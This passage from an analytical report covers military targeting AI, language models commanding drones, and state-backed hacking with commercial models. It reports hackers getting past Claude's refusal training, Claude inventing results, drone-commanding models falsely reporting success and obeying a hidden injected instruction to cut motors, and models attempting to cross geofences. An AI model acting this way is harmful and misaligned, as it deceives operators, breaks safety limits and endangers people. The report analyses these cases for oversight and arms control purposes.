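| Ranking algorithm | Orders the available aircraft | Formulas about weapons, perhaps with no learned weights |
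| Analysts and officers | Confirm the label and order the strike | Procedures, permissions and logs |

The image recognisers are the easiest part to identify as military. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that developers first trained Maven's models for Somalia on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Training one recogniser might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book.

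These models also need retraining when the war changes. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an American targeting cell in Europe found that its recognisers performed poorly with snow and tanks. Manson says that staff gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight. Retraining would have changed the recognisers' fingerprints, whereas staff could have prepared a language model for the same war by giving it new instructions and reports, without changing its fingerprint.

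However, Maven's copy of Claude may have different weights from the commercial version. Lawfare describes Claude Gov as Anthropic's defence-focused AI.

The Ukrainian case also shows why a whole system can be hard to inspect, because the recogniser and the weapon belonged to different countries. The Americans found Russian forces and passed their locations to the Ukrainians, who sometimes fired within seconds. An agreement that covered only one of the two countries would have covered only part of the system.

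### What the speed figures measure

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven before Claude was added to it, had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Probasco's team based the study on interviews and a visit to one exercise, and left out operational details it considered unsuitable for publication. Readers therefore can't tell whether the 20 people matched the older cell's speed, accuracy or number of targets, or whether they could have kept it up in a real war.

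The interviews ended in February 2024, nine months before Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership, so Claude can't explain the hundredfold reduction in staff. Image recognition, digital approvals and putting all the data in one place probably explain some of it. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If so, eliminating the gathering alone would make them up to $1/0.03 \approx 33$ times faster.

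An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handled Maven's image models, gave Manson the only public estimate that separates the two kinds of AI. The official credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. If the gains multiply, the total is fiftyfold. For the whole process to become five times faster, the language model must speed up steps that took at least 80% of the remaining time, because

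$$\frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5$$

even if those steps become instantaneous. That is plausible if staff spent most of their day reading and writing reports, but the official gave no measurements to check it against.

Even the tenfold figure for computer vision is hard to reconcile with other accounts. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* reports that Maven's image tools and related technologies cut the time to develop and strike a target from days to minutes. A cut from one day to ten minutes, for example, would be a 144-fold gain. The two figures may cover different parts of the process. Fortune (2026) quotes a comparison with the Second World War and Vietnam, when up to six months could pass between reconnaissance and bombing, but a worst case from those wars is a poor baseline for judging Maven.

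The largest figure comes from the 2026 Iran war, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the number doesn't have to be due to AI, although Central Command says AI helped speed up its work. Many of the first day's targets were probably fixed sites. Albergotti reports that Central Command keeps a list of such sites, compiled by the US over decades, so the daily total depends partly on how many aircraft and missiles are ready. The full campaign hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day.

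Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* gives better evidence that the war increased the use of language models. Peak daily use reached about 20 billion tokens, 45 times the earlier level, while overall use of Maven on classified networks rose by 89%. Part of the increase in tokens may come from agents, which can use many tokens on a single task. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what the models produced in the war. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complains that even basic information about the effectiveness and safety of the Pentagon's AI is lacking.

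Language models could probably speed up other military work too, if they had the data. Researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied ammunition supply and the 72-hour cycle for planning daily air missions. They concluded that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. If they are right, a military may gain more from connecting those files than from installing a better model.

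### A planning experiment with ordinary GPT-4

An older experiment isolates the language model's contribution much better than the wartime figures do. In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory had two of OpenAI's commercial models plan an attack in a militarised version of the computer game StarCraft II. They used GPT-4 Turbo and a version of GPT-4 that also accepts images, and changed neither model's weights.

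The prompt described the model's role as a commander's assistant and included a few sentences of military doctrine on forms of attack and defence. It also gave the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit. The 16 friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The model could use two commands, `attack_move_unit`, which sent a unit to a point on the map, fighting anything on the way, and `engage_target_unit`, which sent a unit to attack a particular enemy. The model wrote a plan assigning one command to each unit, and ordinary software turned the plan into moves in the game.

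The score rewarded crossing bridges and destroying enemies, and penalised retreats and losses:

$$R = 10(c+k) - 10(r+l),$$

where $c$ counts units advancing over bridges, $k$ enemy units destroyed, $r$ retreats back over a bridge and $l$ friendly units lost. Each variant of the system produced five plans, and the game played each plan ten times, for 50 runs per variant. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so these runs are closer to five independent tests than to 50.

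Goecks and Waytowich compared the plans with published results from agents trained on the scenario through reinforcement learning (trial and error). The best of these agents had trained in 112,000 simulated battles. GPT-4 Turbo beat all of them on average without training in any, while the image version did about as well as the earlier agents. Both improved after written feedback, and the best variant scored 3.4% below a human expert's average over 15 attempts.

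Some of the result came from the feedback. Every plan received the same two comments, and the second supplied a good part of a plan by sending the scout to a particular bridge and splitting most of the other units into two groups to attack the enemy artillery. Goecks and Waytowich also didn't test a version without the doctrine, so it isn't clear how much those few sentences helped a model that had probably been trained on plenty of text about warfare.

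The language model's plans also lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because each unit received one order at the start and followed it until the battle ended, while the human and the trained agents could keep adjusting. The score only partly reflects these losses, because getting four more units across a bridge offsets losing four more. A scaffold that updated the model on the battle every few seconds and let it issue new orders might reduce the losses without changing any weights.

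This was an easy test of war planning because the enemy mostly held fixed positions and the scenario had no civilians or supply problems. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. But the comparison with the trained agents is still useful for arms control, because a ban on training models for combat would have covered those agents but not the commercial model that beat them.

### Agents that start without a question

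GPT-4 planned an attack when someone asked it to, whereas software the Pentagon announced in June 2026 looks for events that need a response. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the military commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The project builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on software from Lumbra, a smaller company that makes tools for coordinating AI.

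Such an agent might detect a new record of the missile launcher, retrieve earlier sightings, call the ranking algorithm and send an officer two ways to attack it. Apart from its trigger, this is the same agent loop as the hospital's. The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. In this example, the officer would make the choice. But if the agents scanned 500 detections and presented only six, they would have made a selection of their own, and the officer might never see the other 494. An agreement that banned AI from selecting targets would have to specify whether this kind of filtering counts as selection.

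Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports a more basic doubt from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it will make things up when a task needs more. This is a reasonable warning about a model working alone, but it has less force when the model can use more tokens or pass the hard calculation to other software, as Maven can when it ranks aircraft. Illia Pashkov, who founded a company called SINT Labs, told Defense One that agents had done weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He was more worried about confident agents running without logs or a responsible human.

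Keeping those logs may be difficult. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but expected governing them all to be nearly impossible. An inspector with a list of approved agents would face the same problem and have less access than the Pentagon does.

Palantir's software can also automate much of what happens after a target is chosen. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, for the defence publication Janes, that once a person approves a target, the platform can connect the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved and passed on targeting information by phone or tablet. In another example, the platform sent a message over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing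 the missile.

These accounts come from Palantir representatives, who have a product to sell and don't say whether a language model was involved. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence work, told Janes that the system can adapt to however much automation a military wants within legal limits. Janes also understands that some European militaries have automated more of the path from sensor to weapon than others. Two NATO members could therefore buy the same platform and, by setting different permissions and procedures, give their officers very different amounts of control.

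### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths. The school's site had once been part of a military base. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, writes that the basic problem was an intelligence record the military had not adequately updated when the site changed.

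AI's share of the blame is still in dispute. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who build target lists for missing new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. In September, Bloomberg reported on a review that the Pentagon has not published. The findings included old intelligence and images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), whose headline overstates the case by naming only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision.

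These accounts are compatible, because Maven could have correctly processed an outdated record and recommended a school as a target, just as the assistant reported six aircraft at Varrow from an old fuel report. The published accounts don't establish which component made the recommendation.

Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, warns that people may rely on the machine so much that their approval becomes a formality. Working faster makes this more likely, and Probasco reports that army leaders want to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, with one person on each decision, each would have 72 seconds per target. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Manson for the podcast, argues that AI has already let Israel strike in Gaza faster and on a larger scale than its military could responsibly process.

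Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, replies that people made deadly mistakes long before AI and that people and machines can catch each other's errors. How well this works depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose the machine wrongly approves 2% of the civilian sites it considers, and an officer misses 5% of such errors. If the officer's misses are independent of the machine's, the combined rate is

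$$0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001,$$

or one site in 1,000. If the officer checks the recommendation against the same outdated record, the rate stays close to 2%, however carefully the officer reads it.

Human review can also fail when the software correctly identifies an object. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, but the detection didn't establish who was inside. A helicopter attack on the vehicle killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected Barakat's claim. Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia after its introduction there in 2017. The military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so it is also hard to show that Maven caused the increase in harm that Shabibi found.

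The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has responded to Minab by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence. AI verification could help, since Albergotti notes that an internet search or a scan of Iranian business listings would have turned up the school. But the software would have to check targets against those sources, or against newer satellite images, instead of against the database that produced the target list.

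## Language models as command interfaces to sensors and drones

In Goecks and Waytowich's war game, GPT-4 wrote the plan and ordinary software moved the units. Real drones can work the same way, because the autopilot already flies the aircraft and mainly needs instructions on where to go. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) connected more than 20 open-weight and commercial models to drones through one program, DroneServer, which contains no model-specific code.

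### From a spoken order to a flight

Suppose an officer at the fictional headquarters says, "Send a drone to look at the bridge, but stay west of the river." Speech-recognition software converts the recording to text, and the language model chooses from a short list of simple actions, such as taking off or flying to a point. It might output `fly_to(drone=4, point="bridge, west bank")`.

The call then goes to a checker, an ordinary program with fixed rules. DroneServer checks who is asking, whether the height and speed are within limits, and whether the destination lies inside a geofence, a boundary that the drone may not cross. If someone had drawn the geofence along the river and the model picked a point on the east bank, the checker would refuse the call and return the broken rule with a suggested fix. Only an accepted call reaches the autopilot, which steers the drone and keeps it stable.

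A checker can catch a forbidden command, but it can't detect that the model has misunderstood an order. If the model picks the wrong bridge on the west bank, its command still passes. Strachan, in *Team Players*, warns that language models tend to fill gaps in an order with assumptions. One of the Pentagon's sample orders, "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure", doesn't specify whose radar to avoid or which instruction to drop if the drone can't follow both.

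A tool call can also direct a sensor. Airbus has defined about 90 specialised agents for military users, including one that sends drones or satellites to collect more information. Airbus doesn't name the language model the agents use, so it isn't clear whether anyone has altered its weights.

### Three jobs with different deadlines

| Job | Example | How often it needs a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Translating an order | "Look at the bridge" becomes a tool call | Once per order |
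| Assigning tasks | Drone 4 takes the bridge, drone 5 the road | Every few seconds or minutes |
| Controlling flight or aim | Correct for a gust, follow a turning truck | Up to hundreds of times a second |

*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a small, locally run model only turns the operator's words into a structured request. Conventional planning software then assigns the drones. The design avoids cloud models because they respond too slowly, and it gives no language model direct control of flight because an invented command could cause a crash.

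If a target moves at speed $v$ and the model takes $\tau$ seconds to decide, the target travels $v\tau$ before the drone responds. A truck moving at 15 metres a second covers 52 metres in 3.5 seconds, which was Gemini 3.7 Flash's typical delay in a drone benchmark. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, in which models received the drone's camera picture and chose whether to move, turn, think or declare that they had arrived, while a conventional controller handled the fast corrections. Gemini succeeded in 87.5% of simulated flights to visible, stationary targets but only 55% when the target moved. GPT-5, which took 1.4 seconds, succeeded in 55% of flights to stationary targets and 62.5% to moving ones.

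Jamming or hills can also cut the link to a distant model. One solution is to send the whole plan in advance. In one of Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, which involved no language model, a script sent DroneServer a plan for a 38-minute flight, and the flight finished even though the script lost its connection for four minutes. When a language model supervised long missions, three of nine succeeded.

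The third obstacle is computing power. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 100 billion weights needs 200 gigabytes of memory, more than two NVIDIA H100s provide. A small drone can't easily carry or power that much hardware. A model with two billion weights needs only about four gigabytes, but Park, Lee and colleagues tested two models of this size, and before fine-tuning both failed every mission involving a single drone.

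Fine-tuning raised one of them, Cosmos3-Edge-2B, from 0% to 31%, and it then did better than the frontier models on a real drone. Before the training, it came close enough to the target in 26% of simulated flights but never declared its arrival. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning to declare arrival. Its success rate at directing other drones fell from 33% to 3%, apparently because of the same training. This evidence suggests that a model small enough for a drone will probably need altered weights, while a large model can command from a data centre with its weights unchanged.

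### How well unmodified models command drones

Park, Lee and colleagues also tested models as commanders of four drones. A single model either flew all four itself or wrote an order for each and left the flying to four copies of Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a commercial model used without fine-tuning. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 50% of 30 simulated missions when it flew the drones itself and 93% when it only gave orders. Using separate copies helped partly because they didn't have to wait for one another. With frontier models, the four drones together could make 29 moves a minute instead of about eight.

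In the hardest missions, the drones had to find three numbered signs, add the numbers and enter the corridor marked with the total. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in eight of ten attempts, and no other commander succeeded in more than four. Every commander had the same pilots and tools, which suggests that the difference came from the commanding model and supports the case for capping models.

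*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) reports a similarly high success rate on a simpler task. Given one written instruction, its drones located an incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions, using three foundation models. The researchers had not yet tested the system on physical drones.

Ramos Silva and Burke ran 1,010 simulated flights with real autopilot software and scored them from flight records. Eight of 11 models passed at least 90% of routine missions with one common autopilot, and seven did so with another. When the scoring also required the drone to hover for the right length of time in the first mission, only one model reached 90% with the first autopilot and three with the second. When asked to hover for about ten seconds, the models came within two seconds of the target in 26 of 110 trials. They have no clock and can let time pass only by making another tool call, so a mission with a deadline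 needs ordinary software to keep time.

The models also reported success after 62 of the 124 failed flights. Ramos Silva and Burke traced 28 of these false reports to messages from their own server, and the other 34 came from the models. The server's message was often the word "success", sent when it had accepted a movement command but the drone had not yet moved. A programmer could fix that wording without changing the weights.

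Models from five providers also flew two real quadcopters inside netted cages. Each model completed an unfamiliar mission on both aircraft, but the ten pairings of model and aircraft took 20 attempts in total.

*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) notes that the same order can lead to different drone behaviour, which is a reason to put firm limits outside the model. In Ramos Silva and Burke's geofence tests, models tried to cross the boundary in 62 of 110 trials and declined to in the other 48. The server blocked every attempt.

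A safeguard that relied on the model's judgement did much worse. Before shutting off the motors, the server required the model to confirm by returning a one-time code. Ramos Silva and Burke hid an instruction to cut the motors in the model's input, and a model that followed the instruction also returned the code. This happened with models of 4 billion and 235 billion weights. The server did not send the confirmation request to a person, who might have noticed the problem.

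An arms inspector may learn more from the checker's settings than from the weights, because the settings determine where the drone can go, which commands are available and whether an officer has to approve them.

### The Pentagon's voice-command contest

The largest public project of this kind is a prize contest worth up to $100 million. The Pentagon wants software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for a fleet of vehicles, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). NextGen Defense reports that entrants supply only software, which must work with existing vehicles after minimal modification. The contest is therefore an example of adding a scaffold to hardware that a military already owns.

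The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that the contest has five phases, and that the later ones go well beyond voice control to include finding and attacking targets. Several defence officials nevertheless wanted generative AI limited to translating commands. This limit is not clear-cut, because a model that mistranslates an attack order can still send drones to the wrong place.

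OpenAI agreed to a limited role in a US drone swarm trial. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said its technology would translate commanders' speech into digital instructions but would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority. StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge* reports that OpenAI would provide only an open-weight model and installation support. Its partners could use the model unchanged or fine-tune it, and the reports do not establish which they chose.

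Other AI companies took different positions. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were reportedly working on the whole project, with an undisclosed model. Google's entry was among those selected, but the company withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review (Bloomberg, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026). Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon about limits on military use (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, 2026). Anthropic presumably thought some version of the work was compatible with its demand for human oversight of autonomous weapons. Neither report specifies which model weights Google or Anthropic offered.

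The Pentagon planned to finish the programme in six months. In November 2026, it announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results once the programme was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't yet compare the entries' error rates with those in the research tests.

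### Demonstrations with retrained or undisclosed models

In February 2026, Scout AI (2026), an American defence start-up, released a video of its Fury software directing a ground vehicle and several drones in California. A commander stated an objective and approved the plan that Fury produced. Fury then sent each vehicle instructions in the format that vehicle already used, without changes to its flight controller.

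TechSpot describes a Scout AI test, apparently the same one, in which a model with more than 100 billion weights delegated work to models with about ten billion weights running on the vehicles. One drone found a truck and destroyed it with an explosive charge, without human intervention at that moment. This fits Scout AI's statement that it keeps a human in the loop if the commander's approval of the plan counted as permission to attack.

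Scout AI retrains general-purpose models from large technology companies for military planning and perception, so these were not unmodified commercial models. According to Flaherty's *Swarm control*, Fury uses a vision-language-action model, which developers make by fine-tuning a model on images, instructions and robot data. Inspectors would need access to the vehicles to check the smaller models. Scout AI estimated that the system needed at least another year of development.

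Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reports that OpenAI and the weapons company Anduril also planned to further train OpenAI models, using Anduril's data about drone threats. The models were meant to help operators of Anduril's Lattice software assess approaching drones more quickly, according to Defense One (2024). This use is closer to interpreting sensor data than to aiming a weapon, but a wrong assessment could lead an operator to fire at the wrong aircraft.

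Drones can also coordinate an attack without any known use of a language model. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) describes a Pentagon experiment called Swarm Forge, in which one drone led three others that struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The contractor, Auterion, said that one person designated the targets and the company's software handled the details. As reported, neither the Pentagon's video nor Auterion's account identified a language model in the software.

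The military projects provide little confirmed evidence of unmodified language models commanding drones. The best evidence comes from civilian research, which shows that they can do this but not that a military could rely on them in combat.

### Can keeping a model in the cloud keep it out of weapons?

When OpenAI agreed to serve the Pentagon's classified networks, it argued that a cloud-only deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons because they "would require edge deployment", meaning a model on the device itself. This makes engineering sense because a weapon that had to query a data centre before every move would be slow, and an enemy could disable it by cutting the connection, a weakness that Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* also describes.

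Anthropic rejected a similar arrangement hours before OpenAI accepted one, according to Hvylya, which cites The Atlantic. Anthropic called the distinction between cloud and edge "less a wall and more of a gradient", since battlefield networks can connect drones to data centres. The Verge's Hayden Field, quoted by Transformer, argues that even if a local machine makes most decisions to kill, powerful algorithms in the cloud may already have made most of the decisions leading up to them.

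The objection is stronger than the argument, because a cloud model can contribute to an autonomous attack without flying or aiming anything. Models running in their providers' clouds commanded Ramos Silva and Burke's aircraft, which carried only an autopilot and a small computer for relaying messages. Suppose the invented headquarters bought drones that could search an area and attack any missile launcher they recognised. A cloud model could choose the area and dispatch the drones with one tool call. If the link then failed, the drones could still attack a launcher that no person had chosen.

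Besides keeping its models in the cloud, OpenAI enforces its limits through contract terms, safety software and its own staff. Those measures might stop the tool call, but the model's location would not. A treaty that banned only language models running on weapons would permit this attack, while a rule requiring a person to choose each target would forbid it wherever the model ran.

OpenAI's cloud commitment also doesn't restrict where other people run its open-weight models. Three models running on a laptop connected to DroneServer and flew simulated aircraft, so a command post or truck could run a commanding model that is too large for a drone. In its contest guidance, the Pentagon warns entrants that their software may eventually have to work in the field "without access to the cloud".

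## State-backed hacking with commercial models

Few public reports on military drones establish whether anyone changed the model's weights, but the evidence from hacking is clearer. Hackers who rent a model through an ordinary account don't have its weights, so anything they add has to be built outside the model. The company that runs the model can also see much of what they do, and some companies have published what they found.

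### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

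The hackers used Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programmers, and built a second scaffold around it. The second scaffold gave tasks to several instances of Claude, tracked each attack's progress and combined the results. It connected Claude to other programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools. Most of those tools were ordinary open-source programs for testing network security, and the hackers wrote code mainly to make everything work together.

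People chose the targets, and Claude mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted stolen data by its likely intelligence value. A person had to approve moving from exploring a network to attacking it, using stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of data to take. The hospital's supply assistant has a similar arrangement. The hackers also had to get past Claude's training to refuse harmful work, and they did so for long enough to launch the campaign.

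Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pattern and pace of the requests, which at peak reached several a second, faster than anyone could type them. If the operators' time was the only limit, automating that much would let the same team run five to ten times as many attacks.

It isn't clear what the percentage measures, though. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People account for 1% to 14% of the time in these examples, mostly below the 10% to 20% that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. The overall figure may include planning and other work not covered by the examples.

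Claude also made the operation less efficient by inventing results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its output. Anthropic considers these false results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### How far outsiders can check the account

Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could search for in their own records. It also didn't set out its evidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking techniques, describes the group more cautiously as a "likely China nexus espionage actor". MITRE's entry is probably not independent confirmation, because every technique it lists carries the same citation, apparently to Anthropic's report.

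Anthropic says it notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations, which could have compared the account with their own records. The company also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI and recommends it for defence against such attacks. But the report is unflattering to Anthropic too, because it shows the company's product helping foreign spies and making things up. The basic account of Claude working through a scaffold seems credible, but the attribution and the 80 to 90% figure depend much more on trusting Anthropic.

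Later cases make the general pattern easier to believe. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that in July 2026 Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an attack in which AI agents mapped 21 connected government systems and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. The ministry's confirmation doesn't by itself establish who was responsible.

### Spies, criminals and students

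Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers December 2025 to August 2026. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes the report's largest case, a campaign against more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic calls the hacker Russian-aligned because the methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group. AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the hacker's malware and rebuilt it after each detection. The hacker also copied mailboxes at makers of drone components, stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent days working out its design.

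The report's other hacking cases involved people with no stated government backing. A group that included Chinese undergraduates had Claude search for software flaws around the clock. One line of this work yielded more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a month. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole more than 2,100 cloud access tokens in about 34 hours. A lone activist attacked European political parties.

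In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) added evidence from outside Anthropic's service. Its main case is a system Google calls `exploit_agent`, which uses newly published security fixes to find the flaws in the old software, then writes and runs an attack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google believes this was the first attack in which AI ran every stage without a person. GTG-1002's operators, by contrast, had to approve the important steps. The Russian-speaking hackers combined frontier models with models on their own computers, and seemed to be targeting French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or state.

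*AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google found both state-linked groups and criminals increasingly using scaffolds that coordinate several agents. An earlier Google report, covered by CyberInsider, described a financially motivated hacker who built and launched a large password-theft operation in under six hours.

Some hackers no longer have to write their own scaffold. Cairn is an open-source scaffold for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers who used Cairn without permission. In what appears to be the same campaign, Chinese-speaking attackers got access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets, according to Zorz's *Attackers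 breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026).

| Operation | Who was behind it | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's attacks on about 30 organisations | Chinese state-sponsored group | Asserted by Anthropic |
| Campaign in Ukraine and Europe | Hacker aligned with Russian state espionage | Probable |
| Attack scaffold under construction, reported by Google | China-nexus group, likely for espionage | Probable |
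| Cairn attacks on at least 19 organisations | Chinese speakers | Unclear |
| `exploit_agent` | Russian speakers | Unclear |
| Search for zero-days | Group including Chinese undergraduates | None stated |
| Theft of cloud access tokens | ShinyHunters affiliates | Criminal |
| Password theft in under six hours | Financially motivated hacker | Criminal |
| Attacks on European political parties | Lone activist | None stated |

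Language alone is weak evidence of state backing, because many people who speak Russian or Chinese don't work for a government. Anthropic no longer considers an operation's sophistication a reliable sign either, because a criminal or an activist can now run the kind of campaign that once needed a skilled team. This also makes an agreement between states harder to enforce, since a government can more plausibly blame an attack on students or criminals.

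More automation doesn't always mean more successful attacks. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes a hacker who gave Cairn the addresses of university systems and told it in plain language to gain access. One attempt took 148 actions over 16 hours and failed. In another case, the agents may have found a zero-day. Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may explain part of the increase, but the count doesn't separate AI-assisted attacks from others.

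### A network that one model could not break into

Anthropic concluded from GTG-1002 that hacking ability increasingly comes from the "orchestration of commodity resources", or connecting ordinary tools well. A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggests this is only part of the explanation. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models did against Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network.

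Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute did not deliberately leave a way in, as it had in earlier tests, and security experts reviewed the design. The models started on a machine with access to the network but no passwords. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that their goal was administrative control of the research systems and that they received no instructions on how to get it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs.

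| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The test was easier than a real attack. The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI system watched for intruders and responded. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, had no cloud systems or real users, and lacked security fixes from September 2026 onward. The testers had switched off one Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. The results therefore don't establish that either Astra model could stay hidden inside a defended ministry.

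These conditions don't explain why Sol failed, because it faced the same network with its safeguards off. Sol did succeed at some other hacking tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on one set of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, Sol succeeded 17% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 39%. In a test of complete attacks, the figures were 27% and 59%.

A moderate difference in skill between models can produce a large difference in success rate over a long attack. If an attack has $n$ steps and the model completes each one independently with probability $p$, the whole attack succeeds with probability $p^n$. Over 30 steps, a model with $p = 0.90$ succeeds 4% of the time, while one with $p = 0.99$ succeeds 74% of the time.

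The same arithmetic shows how a scaffold could help the weaker model. If the scaffold detects every failed step and has the model retry it once, and the two tries are independent, the chance of completing a step rises from 0.90 to $1 - 0.10^2 = 0.99$, the same as the stronger model's without retries. Retrying doesn't help with a step the model has no chance of completing.

Zero Energy may have contained such steps. The institute observed both Astra models forming hypotheses about the network, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its earlier simulations. If Sol couldn't do that kind of research, a scaffold that only managed retries would not have been enough. The institute says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, and it thinks better scaffolds could improve on its reported results. The test therefore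 doesn't establish a limit on what scaffolds can do, but the result fits Kim and colleagues' finding that tuned scaffolds didn't beat stronger alternatives on the hardest civilian tasks.

The change since spring also came with new models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to the AI Security Institute, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

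### What an inspector would have found

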